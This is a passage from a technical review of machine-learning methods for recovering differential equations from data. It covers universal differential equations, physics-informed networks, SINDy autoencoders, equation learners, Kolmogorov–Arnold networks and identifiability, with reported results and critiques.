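| 0% | −1.000y + xy − yz | −1.003y + xy − yz |
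| 2% | −1.005y + xy − yz | 0.041 − 1.435y + 0.859xy − 0.743yz − 0.056y² |
| 5% | −0.995y + xy − yz | −1.398y + 0.991xy − 0.692yz, plus six small terms |

With noise, some of the separate searches must have returned wrong formulas, so a researcher who trained only one network could easily have been misled. Averaging the networks' outputs before the search gave the right form up to 5% noise, but the method was generally not robust at 10%. The choice of constants probably helped too, because every constant in the true system is 1 and PySR favours short formulas, which gives xy an advantage over 0.9xy.

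Beyond the training period, the network's forecasts soon went wrong, while the recovered equation tracked all three species up to t = 20, ten times the length of the training data.

Grigorian and colleagues then hid two variables, x and y, of a five-variable version of the Lorenz system, along with both of their equations. From 25 noise-free measurements of each remaining variable, they recovered

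dx/dt = 9.9994(y − x)

dy/dt = x(35.004 − z) − y

The true constants are 10 and 35. These equations predicted the chaotic system accurately to about t = 5, although the training data ended at t = 0.25. With 0.3% noise, the equations still had the right form, but their predictions were accurate only to about t = 3.5. The network's own forecast was unstable.

### Replacing the solver with a penalty

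A physics-informed neural network avoids the solver altogether. It takes a time and returns the state at that time, and its training penalises any departure from a differential equation. The usual version requires the form of the equation in advance. Podina, Eastman and Kohandel (2023), in *Universal Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, add a second network for the unknown terms. If ŝ(t) is the first network and U the second, the loss for an ordinary differential equation is

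L = (1/n) Σₖ ‖ŝ(tₖ) − sₖ‖² + (1/m) Σⱼ ‖dŝ/dt − f(ŝ) − U(ŝ)‖²

The first sum compares ŝ with the n measurements. The second checks the equation at m other times, called collocation points, which need no measurements. The program can differentiate ŝ exactly, so it needs no finite differences. The formula comes from U, and ŝ is only a smooth curve through the data.

A penalty enforces the equation, so the curve can deviate from it slightly, whereas a UDE's trajectory must satisfy the current equation at every moment. The gradient also doesn't have to pass through a long product of factors.

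Podina and colleagues used the same predator–prey system as Rackauckas and colleagues. With 10 noise-free measurements, increasing the number of collocation points (the times at which the equation is checked) from 100 to 10,000 reduced the mean squared error in the unknown terms from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. With 5 measurements, extra collocation points made no difference, and with a single measurement the method failed completely. So extra collocation points can substitute for data only when there are already enough data to determine the terms fairly well.

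They also compared their method with a UDE on 12 data sets, some sparse and some noisy. For each data set, they ran AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program, on both unknown terms. It found the form xy in 16 of 24 attempts with the physics-informed networks and in 8 of 24 with the UDE. (One of the eight has a constant of −9.25 where the true value is −0.9, probably a misprint.) The UDE did better on the densest noise-free data, where AI Feynman recovered both terms with the UDE but only one with the physics-informed networks. Above 5% noise, it recovered neither term with the physics-informed networks. The table gives only one result for each case, and Rackauckas and colleagues saw recovery vary widely from run to run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

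Podina and colleagues note that the method cannot identify which derivatives to include, so the user still has to decide what the unknown term may depend on. In a test on the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid flow, the unknown term was −u ∂u/∂x, so the second network needed the spatial derivative as an input. The error in the recovered term was 0.02, compared with 0.0003 for the flow itself.

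### Choosing the next experiment

If several formulas fit the existing data, a new experiment may separate them. *Optimal Experimental Design for Universal Differential Equations* (2024) had already combined UDEs with the planning of experiments. Strouwen and Micluța-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Experimental Design for Missing Physics*, use the formulas from symbolic regression to plan each experiment. Their simulated bioreactor is the one that Strouwen later analysed with Bayesian symbolic regression. The method has to find the microbes' growth rate as a function of the food concentration, c:

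μ(c) = 0.421c/(4.39 + c)

Each experiment provides 15 hourly measurements of c and nothing else. The researcher can change the feeding rate every hour. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a UDE on all the data so far, with a network in place of μ.
2. Run symbolic regression on the network and keep the ten best formulas.
3. For any feeding schedule, simulate the reactor with each formula. For each of the 45 pairs of formulas, find the largest squared difference between their predicted measurements, and average these values.
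4. Choose the schedule with the highest average, run the experiment, and start again.

The first experiment had no feeding, so the concentration stayed low and the data did not show how growth behaved at high concentrations. Some of the formulas predicted that growth would keep rising with c, and others that it would stay below 0.1 per hour. The second schedule distinguished between these two groups by feeding the reactor at close to the maximum rate almost throughout.

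The correct form then appeared among the ten, but the formulas still gave different values at medium concentrations. The third schedule raised the concentration to that range and held it there by feeding more each hour as the microbes multiplied. Afterward, the search program's default rule ranked 0.423c/(c + 4.63) first, with a score of 3.08, and 0.379e^(−1.55/c) second, with 2.79.

Strouwen and Micluța-Câmpeanu also ran five sets of three experiments with random feeding, and none of the sets led to the correct form. Random feeding is a weak baseline, though, because for a function of one variable a researcher could have planned the designed experiments by hand, which covered low, high and then medium concentrations. The method would probably help more with a term that depends on several variables, where gaps in the data are harder to see, but they tested it only on this reactor.

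## When the measured variables are not those of the law

The methods described so far search for a formula in the variables the researcher supplies. But instruments record what is easy to measure, and the law may have a short formula only in other variables.

### One law in two sets of variables

*An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) gives the example of a pendulum filmed by a camera. In terms of its angle θ, a pendulum of length 1 obeys

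d²θ/dt² = −g sin θ

Motion-tracking software returns the position (x, y) of the weight instead. Substituting x = sin θ and y = −cos θ gives

d²x/dt² = gxy − x(ẋ² + ẏ²)

d²y/dt² = −gx² − y(ẋ² + ẏ²)

One term has become six, and the longer form isn't unique. Because x² + y² = 1 at every moment, −gx² can be replaced by −g + gy². A regression on the tracked positions would therefore include candidate terms that are exactly collinear.

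Other changes of variable leave no short form at all. Suppose x decays as dx/dt = −x, but a distorting sensor reports u = x + x⁵. Each reading corresponds to exactly one x, so the sensor loses no information. Differentiating gives

du/dt = −x − 5x⁵ = −5u + 4x

The last step is to write x in terms of u by solving x⁵ + x = u, but no formula built from arithmetic and roots gives the solution. A network could easily learn the curve and symbolic regression could approximate it, but nobody would guess from the approximation that the law has one term.

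Large numbers of measurements make things worse. Three variables have 20 polynomial terms up to third order, while 128 variables have 366,145.

### The SINDy autoencoder

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, train a network to find the variables and the equation together. They start from an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder E compresses the measurements x into a few numbers, z = E(x), called latent coordinates, and the decoder D reconstructs x from z. An ordinary autoencoder only has to preserve information, so its coordinates need not have a short law. Champion and colleagues therefore add a sparse regression, dz/dt = Θ(z)Ξ, and train its weights along with the two networks. The loss is

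‖x − D(z)‖² + λ₁‖ẋ − J_D Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₂‖J_E ẋ − Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₃‖Ξ‖₁

J_E and J_D hold the partial derivatives of the encoder and decoder. By the chain rule, they convert rates of change from one set of variables to the other.

The first term makes the decoder reproduce the measurements. The third compares the equation's rates of change with those of the latent coordinates, but on its own it can be reduced by shrinking z, without improving the equation. If the encoder makes z a thousand times smaller, the squared error falls by a factor of a million, and the decoder can undo the shrinking. The second term prevents this by making the comparison in the units of the data. The last term is the LASSO penalty on Ξ, which here also pushes the encoder towards coordinates that need few candidate terms.

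Every 500 passes through the data, the program permanently deletes candidates whose weights are below 0.1. It then trains for another 1,000 passes without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage.

Champion and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz system, which has seven terms:

dz₁/dt = 10(z₂ − z₁)

dz₂/dt = z₁(28 − z₃) − z₂

dz₃/dt = z₁z₂ − (8/3)z₃

They hid the three variables in 128 measurements, each a different mixture of the variables and their cubes. The best seven-term result was

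dz₁/dt = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂

dz₂/dt = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃

dz₃/dt = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂

The method recovered the law, although the resulting system looks different. Shifting z₃ and rescaling the variables turns it into the Lorenz system with constants of 10.0, 27.7 and 2.7, and 0.9 where the original has 1.

However, it did so in only two of ten training runs. The other eight runs produced equations with at least ten terms, although all ten runs left less than 1% of the variance unexplained. The two equations with exactly ten terms had the lowest errors, so a researcher who selected by error alone would have chosen one of them.

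On simulated video of a pendulum, with 2,601 pixels per frame, five of ten runs produced d²z/dt² = −sin z. These five also predicted best, so a researcher could have picked them without knowing the true equation. In a third test, on a simulated spiral wave, six runs produced a nonlinear oscillation and three a linear one, with similar errors. The data came from a single starting condition, and the encoder can probably adjust its coordinates to fit either equation.

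The encoder and decoder are still ordinary networks. For Lorenz trajectories that started outside the training range, the relative error in ẋ rose from 0.0002 to 0.126. Champion and colleagues suggest retraining the autoencoder on new data while keeping the equation's terms fixed. The method also needs nearly noise-free measurements. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) addresses this limitation by adding a network to separate out the noise.

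### Distilling the law after learning the coordinates

Tan and colleagues used a simpler version of the Lorenz problem to test SymTorch. They simulated one trajectory of 160,000 steps, with 2.7 in place of 8/3, and used a random linear map to turn the three variables into ten measurements. They used the first half for training and the second half for testing.

Their encoder is a linear map from ten numbers to three, plus a constant. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units takes the three latent coordinates, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and returns their rates of change. The decoder is the encoder's pseudo-inverse, which converts these rates back into ten numbers, and training compares them with the true derivatives. After training, PySR searched for formulas for the network's three outputs, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It returned

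dh₁/dt = (11.59 − 0.14h₃)(h₃ − h₁) + (0.82h₂ + 4.16)(0.61h₁ + h₂ + 0.50h₃ + 7.09) − 34.48

dh₂/dt = −h₁(0.34h₂ + 4.46) − (h₂ + 0.53)(0.01h₃² − 16.31) + 8.72h₃

dh₃/dt = (h₁ − h₃ + 48.96 + 0.04h₂(h₂ + h₃))(18.03 − 0.18h₁) − (11.46 − 0.86h₃)h₂ − 884.58

Tan and colleagues then replaced the network with the formulas and trained the encoder for another 200 passes. On the second half of the trajectory, the mean squared error in the derivatives was 8.18 for the network, and for the formulas it was 15.65 before the extra training and 12.66 after it. All three errors are small compared with the variance of the derivatives, about 8,631.

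The ranking reversed on 200 new trajectories with random starting states, where both versions of the formulas had substantially lower errors than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its single training trajectory. Its ReLU units may also have contributed. They make the network's output piecewise linear, so it continues in straight lines far from the data, while the true vector field curves.

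### Are these formulas the Lorenz system?

When the formulas are simulated and the results mapped back through a linear transformation, they trace the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor, the set of states that the Lorenz system's trajectories settle onto. Tan and colleagues write that the dynamics "take Lorenz form" in the learned coordinates. They attribute the differences between the formulas and the true equations partly to the coordinates being arbitrary and partly to the network being imperfect.

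The coordinates can't explain all of the difference. The ten measurements are linear functions of the Lorenz variables z, and the encoder is linear apart from a constant, so h = Mz + b for some matrix M and vector b. If M has an inverse, the exact law in the new coordinates is

dh/dt = M f(M⁻¹(h − b))

where f is the Lorenz vector field. No term in f multiplies more than two variables together. Replacing each variable with a weighted sum of h₁, h₂, h₃ and a constant still gives products of at most two, and multiplying by M only adds the equations together in different proportions. The exact law is therefore quadratic in any coordinates that this encoder can learn.

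The published formulas contain cubic terms. The second includes −0.01h₂h₃² when multiplied out, and the third contains about −0.007h₁h₂² and −0.007h₁h₂h₃. The formulas therefore approximate the Lorenz system and are not the same system in other coordinates. Fine-tuning doesn't affect this conclusion, because it changes only the encoder.

Another check does not depend on the cubic terms. The divergence of a vector field measures how fast a small volume of states grows or shrinks, and a linear change of variables leaves it the same. For this Lorenz system it is −(10 + 1 + 2.7) = −13.7 everywhere. For the published formulas it is

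−10.8 − 0.16h₁ + 2.08h₂ + 0.14h₃ − 0.01h₃² − 0.007h₁h₂

which changes by about 2 whenever h₂ changes by 1.

Formulas with these faults probably fit so well because the Lorenz attractor is close to a two-dimensional surface, on which some terms are nearly collinear, as they were for the settled flow past a cylinder. Training on many trajectories that start away from the attractor would probably help. Restricting the search to quadratic formulas probably would too, but a researcher with an unknown system would not know to do this.

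PySR's preference for short formulas also helped little here. The Lorenz system has seven terms in its own variables, but mixing the variables can produce as many as 30, ten for each equation. In the SINDy autoencoder, the penalty on terms influences the coordinates during training, whereas Tan and colleagues fixed the coordinates before the search began. Their training loss includes what they call a sparsity term, but it penalises the squared lengths of h and dh/dt. Rotating the axes doesn't change these lengths, so the term can't favour the axes in which the law is short.

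### What remains arbitrary, and what can fix it

Even a perfect method would not automatically return the physical variables. In *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that measurements alone do not determine the orientation, scale, order or origin of learned coordinates. For three variables, a linear transformation plus a shift has 12 free parameters. The messages in graph networks were similarly ambiguous because they were mixtures of force components. A nonlinear encoder has far more freedom because it can also bend the coordinate axes.

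Sparsity removes much of this freedom, since mixing the variables usually adds terms. It does not fix the scale. Doubling every Lorenz variable halves the weights of the products but leaves seven terms. It may not fix the axes either. Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, give this example:

dz₁/dt = −z₂ + z₁³ + z₁z₂²

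dz₂/dt = z₁ + z₁²z₂ + z₂³

Now let z₁ = w₁ + w₂ and z₂ = w₁ − w₂. The equations become

dw₁/dt = w₂ + 2w₁³ + 2w₁w₂²

dw₂/dt = −w₁ + 2w₁²w₂ + 2w₂³

Both versions have six terms, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer one. They have the same number because the original law is symmetric under rotation of the axes.

In other systems, symmetry can help. The Lorenz equations stay the same if z₁ and z₂ both change sign. If the learned equations must have this symmetry in the same form, z₃ cannot mix with the other two variables, and the origin of z₁ and z₂ is fixed. That cuts the free numbers from 12 to six, and sparsity can then deal with the remaining mixing between z₁ and z₂.

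Setting a variable's scale and origin requires a reference from outside the equation, such as two known positions in a video. The choice of candidate functions can also provide a reference. The pendulum equation is exactly −sin z only if z is in radians, so a list that contains sin z but not sin 2z or sin 3z favours radians.

Experiments can supply more information. Trenta and colleagues first separate the variables, using data from a simulation that sometimes intervenes on one of them. Each learned variable then depends on only one true variable, but it may be a distorted version of it, like the sensor reading u. A second stage learns to re-express each variable separately so that the equations become sparse.

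They prove a limited guarantee for this approach. Suppose the equations and the distortions are polynomials, no terms cancel by coincidence, and the learned equations are as sparse as the true ones (counting terms after factoring out powers of each equation's own variable). Then each true variable is a constant times a power of the learned one. That power can differ from 1. For example, if dz/dt = −z and w is the cube root of z, then dw/dt = −w/3, which is as short as the equation for z.

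Trenta and colleagues' final model uses general networks for the re-expression because polynomials trained poorly, so the proof does not cover it. The model still worked well on a predator–prey system hidden in 128 measurements. The best version returned constants of 0.67, −1.34, −1.00 and 1.00 for true values of 0.67, −1.33, −1 and 1, with no extra terms. Without the second stage, the prey equation had 12 terms instead of two. For this comparison, they used the true variables to convert the learned equations, which would be impossible for an unknown system.

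### Equations from video

Video of two independent pendulums gave a less convincing result. The true law for each is d²z/dt² = −sin z, and Trenta and colleagues describe their equations as nearly identical to it. Their first equation has −0.27z − 0.61 sin(1.05z) on the right-hand side. For small angles this is about −0.91z, close to the true −z, but for an upright pendulum (z = π) it gives −0.75 instead of zero. The SINDy autoencoder did worse on the same videos because it failed to separate the two pendulums.

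Zhu and colleagues study systems driven by a known outside force. A single frame shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving, so their encoder takes a short sequence of recent frames. The force appears only in the candidate terms of the equation, not in the encoder's input. They first tested the method on three simulated systems with 64 measurements each. It recovered the equation of a damped pendulum directly, but the equations it found for an oscillator and a rotating body matched the true ones only after a linear change of variables and a shift.

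In their video tests, the prediction error over the whole forecast was 10.4% for a Van der Pol oscillator, 17.5% for a vibrating beam and 10.9% for the wake behind a cylinder. The oscillator's equation had the expected form. No exact short equation is known for the wake, so that test measures only prediction accuracy. A latent equation that predicts well is useful, but its coordinates may still have no physical meaning.

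Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel2Phys*, describe the difficulty as circular, because one needs the dynamics to find good variables and good variables to find the dynamics. Their system uses a multimodal language model to alternate between the two tasks. For moving objects, it tracks positions in the image, which avoids arbitrary latent coordinates but would give the long form of the pendulum's law. For less distinct phenomena, it trains an autoencoder, fits a sparse equation, and then retrains the autoencoder with a penalty for disagreeing with that equation. They report 45% lower extrapolation error than earlier methods. However, if the first equation is wrong, retraining can distort the coordinates to fit it, so agreement between the equation and the coordinates is not independent evidence for either.

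## Networks whose weights can be read as an equation

In distillation, the network approximates the system and the formula then approximates the network. A network that uses only operations found in formulas avoids the second approximation, because writing out its calculation gives the equation. But the designer has to choose the operations in advance, and such networks tend to be harder to train.

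### Multiplying out a polynomial network

A conventional layer passes weighted sums through a fixed curve such as tanh, so writing out the whole network gives nothing readable. Fronk and Petzold leave out the curves and multiply weighted sums together instead. Suppose a very small network for the prey equation dx/dt = 1.5x − xy has learned the sums

p = 2x + 0.01y

q = 0.75 − 0.5y

and returns their product. Multiplying out gives

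dx/dt = 1.5x − xy + 0.0075y − 0.005y²

The first two terms are the law, and the other two come from the weight of 0.01, which should be zero. The coefficients in the multiplied-out formula can be interpreted, but individual weights can't, because doubling every weight in p and halving every weight in q leaves the product unchanged.

Multiplying by a third weighted sum would produce terms up to third order. Fronk and Petzold's networks compute many such products side by side, carry earlier results forward and add everything up at the end. They train the network as a neural ODE, and a computer algebra program then multiplies out the layers. These are their results for noise-free predator–prey data:

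| Highest order | Terms per equation | Prey constants (true: 1.5, −1) | Predator constants (true: −3, 1) | Largest spurious coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.500000, −1.000000 | −3.000000, 1.000000 | 0.0000004 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.483, −0.989 | −2.980, 0.994 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.499, −0.999 | −2.997, 0.997 | 0.001 |

No coefficient comes out as exactly zero, so someone still has to prune the formula. Fronk and Petzold suggest dropping terms whose coefficients are small and change from one network to the next. Pruning matters a great deal for extrapolation. The third-order prey equation includes the term −0.00062x³, which is negligible in the training data, where x stays below about 7. With 50 prey and no predators, the correct growth rate is 75. The unpruned equation gives 10.8, and the pruned one gives 74.1.

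Lee and colleagues used a trainable list of candidate terms, which can represent the same polynomials with one weight per coefficient. For 20 variables, such a list would need 1,771 weights to cover all terms up to third order. Products of sums can need far fewer weights when there are many variables, but the list is easier to prune during training because each weight in a product affects several coefficients.

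For the Van der Pol oscillator, the third-order network recovered the constants to seven digits. It also reproduced the repeating loop from the new starting point where the conventional neural ODE had failed. These systems are all polynomial, but Fronk and Petzold also tried one that is not, dx/dt = cos y, dy/dt = −sin x. A sixth-order network approximated this vector field better than a conventional network, which learned only one of the field's repeating spirals. However, a polynomial network's equation cannot contain a cosine. Far from the data, the network's output grows without limit, while the true rates stay between −1 and 1. Raising the order also makes the formula unreadable. They tried order 15, which allows 136 terms in each equation.

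### Equation learners

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, had already used a wider set of operations. Each layer of their equation learner (EQL) forms weighted sums and sends them to units that each apply a fixed operation. Some units leave the sum unchanged, some take its sine or cosine, and some multiply two sums. With several layers, the network can build nested functions.

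Most of these units are unnecessary for any given law, so training has to remove them. It runs in three phases:

1. For the first quarter of training there is no penalty, so the weights can move freely. A penalty at this stage tends to trap them at zero.
2. A LASSO penalty then pushes unneeded weights towards zero.
3. For the last 5% of training, the program fixes every weight below 0.001 at zero and removes the penalty, so that the remaining constants can recover from the shrinkage.

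In one test, Martius and Lampert used 1,000 random states of a simulated pendulum, with angles and velocities between −2 and 2. The network was trained to predict the rates of change divided by g = 9.81, with some noise added. The network's equations were sin(−x₁) for the acceleration, which is exactly right, and 0.103x₂ for the velocity, where the true constant is 0.102. On states up to twice as far from zero, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.364 for a conventional network. Inside the training range, the two networks were about equally accurate.

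Training does not always find the right formula. One of their test functions was

y = ⅓[(1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄]

In nine of ten runs, the network learned an approximation that used a cosine. Its average error far outside the training range was 0.35, little better than the conventional network's 0.40. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine units, the network learned the correct formula in every run, but a researcher studying an unknown law would not know which units to remove.

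Another test function contained a term of the form x₂ cos θ, where θ depends on x₁. The selected network replaced this product with a sum of two waves. That can work because

sin(θ + 0.4x₂) − sin(θ − 0.4x₂) = 2 cos θ sin(0.4x₂)

which is close to 0.8x₂ cos θ when x₂ is small. The substitute needed five active units and the true formula at least six, so a preference for simple formulas favoured the wrong one. It even extrapolated well to twice the training range, though it must eventually fail, because the waves are bounded and the product is not.

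### Adding division

The first equation learner had no division operation, so it could not represent the equations of a pendulum hanging from a moving cart. Far from the training data, its error was about as large as a conventional network's (0.180 against 0.195), and closer to the training data its error was larger (0.062 against 0.018).

Division is difficult to train because a/b and its gradient become enormous when b is near zero. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) allows division only in the last layer and only for positive denominators. If b falls below a threshold, the unit returns zero and the loss adds a penalty. The threshold shrinks during training, so the unit gradually becomes true division. Every 50 passes through the data, the program also checks random inputs from outside the training range, whose correct outputs are unknown,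 and penalises small denominators and implausibly large outputs.

With this change, the median extrapolation error for the cart and pendulum was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for a conventional network. However, the worst of the ten runs had an error of 4.20, which is higher than the 0.96 obtained by predicting zero everywhere.

Those figures also depend on some data from outside the training range. Each run of an equation learner produces one formula, so Sahoo and colleagues trained networks with many penalty strengths and depths, then chose among the results. For most of the randomly generated formulas they tested, accuracy on the training range and simplicity were not enough to identify the right candidate. With about 40 measurements from the extrapolation region, they could pick it out from more than a hundred. They chose among the conventional networks using the same extra data, so the comparison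 is fair, but someone who cannot measure outside the training range should expect worse results.

A control experiment by Sahoo and colleagues is more convincing. They recorded two 20-second runs of a simulated cart with a hanging pole, pushed at random, and used one for training and the other for model selection. A controller using the learned equations could usually swing the pole up and balance it, although the upright position was far outside the training data. A controller using a conventional network only swung the pole around.

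In *Symbolic regression via neural networks*, Boddupalli, Matchen and Moehlis also train a deep network that produces a symbolic expression, and they report accurate results for several classical dynamical systems.

### Learning the curves instead of choosing them

An equation learner can use only the functions that its designer put in. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn the functions too. Every connection, or edge, carries its own adjustable curve, and every node adds up what it receives:

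node j = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

Each φ is a spline, a curve made of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. The name comes from a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from one-variable functions and addition. The theorem does not guarantee that these one-variable functions are readable, and *KANDy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) points out that the inner ones are often jagged and fractal.

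A researcher can plot each curve and match it to a known function. The standard program, pykan, does the matching after training by fitting a + b·h(cx + d) to each edge, where h comes from a list that includes sine and the square. A KAN therefore needs a second approximation, but fitting a curve in one variable is much easier than searching for a whole formula.

Products are awkward because nodes only add. A KAN can build xy in two layers, using

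xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

The first layer needs straight lines with slopes of 1 and −1, and the second needs two parabolas whose x² and y² terms cancel. If one slope is 1.02 instead of 1, the result is 1.01xy plus a spurious 0.01x² term.

Such errors can build up over several layers. Slote and colleagues trained a KAN with two hidden layers on a geometric map made of three quadratic formulas in four variables. Many of its edges matched sines or cosines closely, with R² up to 0.999, but the complete formula pykan extracted was just three constants. The network had also learned the map badly, so matching the curves was only part of the problem. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) say in *Symbolic-KAN* that a deep KAN written out in full can be as opaque as a conventional network.

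Two studies combine KANs with other methods. In *KAN-SR*, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) use symmetries and separable parts to break a problem into smaller ones, and they recover known equations from a set of physics formulas. *Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural ODEs for Interpretable Learning and Symbolic Discovery* (2025) puts KANs inside a neural ODE and can work from indirect measurements such as accelerations.

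### Making the curves match known functions during training

If the matching happens only after training, the training does not push the curves toward functions on the list. *SINDy-KANs* (Howard, Brunton and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs a small sparse regression on every edge throughout training. The loss includes the network's error, the resulting formula's error, and a penalty on the number and size of the formula's terms.

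For the function cos(x² + y), their method returned 0.9999 cos(1.0000x² + 0.9999y). The formula from pykan was

0.020x − 0.028y − 0.564 sin(1.795x − 0.164y + 3.479)

which has no x² at all. Howard and colleagues can also learn constants inside functions. In a simulated flow made of sines and cosines, they recovered five of six frequencies to within 0.1%. They print the sixth as 1.2221, where the true value is 1.122, so two digits may have been swapped. They had told the network that the equations contained only sines and cosines of scaled variables.

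Their result for the Lorenz system is almost exact, with constants such as −10.00001 and 28.00002. But they had added multiplication nodes and restricted the edges to straight lines, so the network could represent only polynomials up to second order. That suits the Lorenz system very well but would rule out the sine in a pendulum's law. Howard and colleagues list noise as a remaining difficulty, along with formulas that get harder to read as the number of variables grows.

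Faroughi and colleagues go further and reduce each unit to a single function. At first a unit computes a weighted mixture of every function on the list, including powers, sines and exponentials. Training gradually concentrates the weights on one function, and the program then fixes that choice and adjusts the remaining constants. In their test on a modified Van der Pol oscillator, the network represents the trajectory as a function of time. The form of the governing equation was known and only its constants were unknown, so this was not a test of equation recovery.

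### One layer, with the products supplied

Slote and colleagues avoid the problem of depth by removing the hidden layers. Each rate of change is then a sum of curves, one for each input, and any products of variables have to be supplied as inputs. This is close to sparse regression, except that the fit can also change the shape of each candidate term.

The method recovered the Hénon map, a chaotic system that moves in discrete steps, with the correct constants. It was less accurate for the Lorenz system, even with the products supplied:

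dx/dt = −8.855x + 9.646y

dy/dt = −0.972xz + 27.378x − 0.7y + 0.178

dz/dt = 1.0xy − 2.702z + 0.859

The coefficient of −0.7 should be −1, and the two constants at the end should not be there. The paper's discussion gives different values for these constants, 0.818 and −4.026. SINDy had recovered the same system much more accurately. The curves' extra flexibility does not help when every true term is linear in one of the inputs.

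It is more useful when the law contains a function that nobody thought to list. Slote and Fish (2026), in *Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Dynamics*, tested a single layer on the sine-Gordon equation, which describes waves in a row of linked pendulums:

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² − sin u

Slote and Fish fitted a smooth surface to noisy simulated data, differentiated the surface, and gave the network five inputs, u and four of its derivatives. The network kept the right two terms in all five runs at every noise level up to 7.5%, and in four of five runs at 10%. They had not specified a sine in advance, but the network's curve for u had that shape, which they identified afterwards by comparing the curve with −sin u.

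For comparison, they gave sin u to a version of SINDy that integrates noisy data instead of differentiating them. At 5% noise, the two methods returned:

| Method | Coefficient of ∂²u/∂x² (true: 1) | Coefficient of sin u (true: −1) | Runs with exactly the right terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 0.879 | −0.790 | 5 of 5 |
| SINDy, given sin u | 1.007 | −0.998 | 2 of 5 |

SINDy's failures were minor and came from an extra term in u with a weight of about −0.012, just past the cut-off of 0.01. A slightly higher threshold would have removed it. The KAN's errors in the constants were much larger. A sensible way to combine the methods would be to use the KAN to discover that the law contains a sine, then add sin u to the list for a sparse regression. Slote and Fish found that sparse regression on the same derivatives, with sin u on the list, matched or beat the KAN's accuracy at every nonzero noise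 level.

They also ran their own version of Howard and colleagues' method and the original code from Faroughi and colleagues on these derivatives. Neither recovered exactly the right terms.

A single layer can discover a function this way only if the law is a sum of one-variable functions. The Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves contains the term −6u ∂u/∂x, so Slote and Fish had to supply the product u ∂u/∂x. The KAN estimated its coefficient of −6 as −4.2 at 1% noise and −2.6 at 10%, with one spurious term. An ordinary sparse regression was closer at 1% noise, at −5.9, but was further off at 10%, at −0.7, and added several spurious terms.

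## Whether data determine a unique equation

A search can work perfectly and still return the wrong equation, because several equations may agree with every measurement. Quadratic and cubic equations, for example, fitted the settled flow past a cylinder almost equally well. Identifiability is the question of whether the data leave only one possibility, and the answer can differ for a network's weights, the function it computes and the formula for that function.

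### Weights, functions and formulas

A neural network's weights are practically never unique, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. In *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, Loman and Baker (2025) therefore consider it uninformative to test whether the weights are unique, and instead test whether the function is. Symbolic regression receives the same inputs and outputs from any two networks that compute the same function, even if their weights differ.

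The data determine a unique function if every network that fits them computes the same one. Otherwise, symbolic regression may return a formula that closely matches the trained network, even though the network's function is one arbitrary choice among several that fit the data.

The formula can be ambiguous even when the network is right at every state the system visited. For example, if y equals x² throughout a trajectory, measurements from that trajectory can't determine whether the law contains y or x².

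An equation is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free measurements of whatever the instruments record would determine it uniquely. It is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data that a researcher has are enough to do so. More measurements of the same kind can make an equation practically identifiable, but only if it is already structurally identifiable. Both terms apply to unknown constants (parametric identifiability) and to unknown functions (functional identifiability).

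### A decay rate that the network can absorb

Loman and colleagues prove that the right-hand side of a neural ODE is structurally identifiable exactly when the data include every state variable. When every variable is measured, perfect data give the rate of change at each observed state, which is the value of the right-hand side there. If a variable is hidden, adding a constant to it and shifting the network's function to match leaves every measured variable unchanged. Even when every variable is measured, identifying the right-hand side requires trajectories from enough starting points to cover the states of interest.

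Writing down part of the equation can introduce an ambiguity that the neural ODE did not have. Suppose a protein X activates its own production at an unknown rate f(X) and decays at an unknown rate d:

dX/dt = f(X) − dX

If d is really 0.5, raise it to 0.8 and add 0.3X to f. Then

(f(X) + 0.3X) − 0.8X = f(X) − 0.5X

and every trajectory from every starting point stays the same. The data determine only the whole right-hand side, which a neural ODE would have learned anyway.

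Loman and colleagues show that in any one-variable equation that adds an unknown function to a known term with a free constant, the function can offset a change in the constant. The same is true in larger systems if the function takes the same variables as the known term and the constant appears in no other equation. For an oscillator with position X and velocity V, where dV/dt = f(X) − kX − cV, the function f can offset a change in the stiffness k but not in the damping c, because f does not depend on velocity.

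The two versions of the protein model describe different biology. In Loman and Baker's simulation, the true production rate is 0.6X³/(X³ + 0.3³), which levels off at 0.6. The alternative adds 0.3X to this rate, so production keeps rising as X increases. The versions also predict different effects from a drug that doubles the decay rate. At X = 0.3, the true production rate and the doubled decay rate are both 0.3, so the protein level holds steady. In the alternative, production is 0.39 and the doubled decay rate is 0.48, so the level falls.

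A symbolic search that favours short formulas would probably drop the extra 0.3X, which would be correct here. But it would drop the term because the formula is shorter without it, not because of the data. If the protein's real production included a linear term, the same search could move that term into the decay rate.

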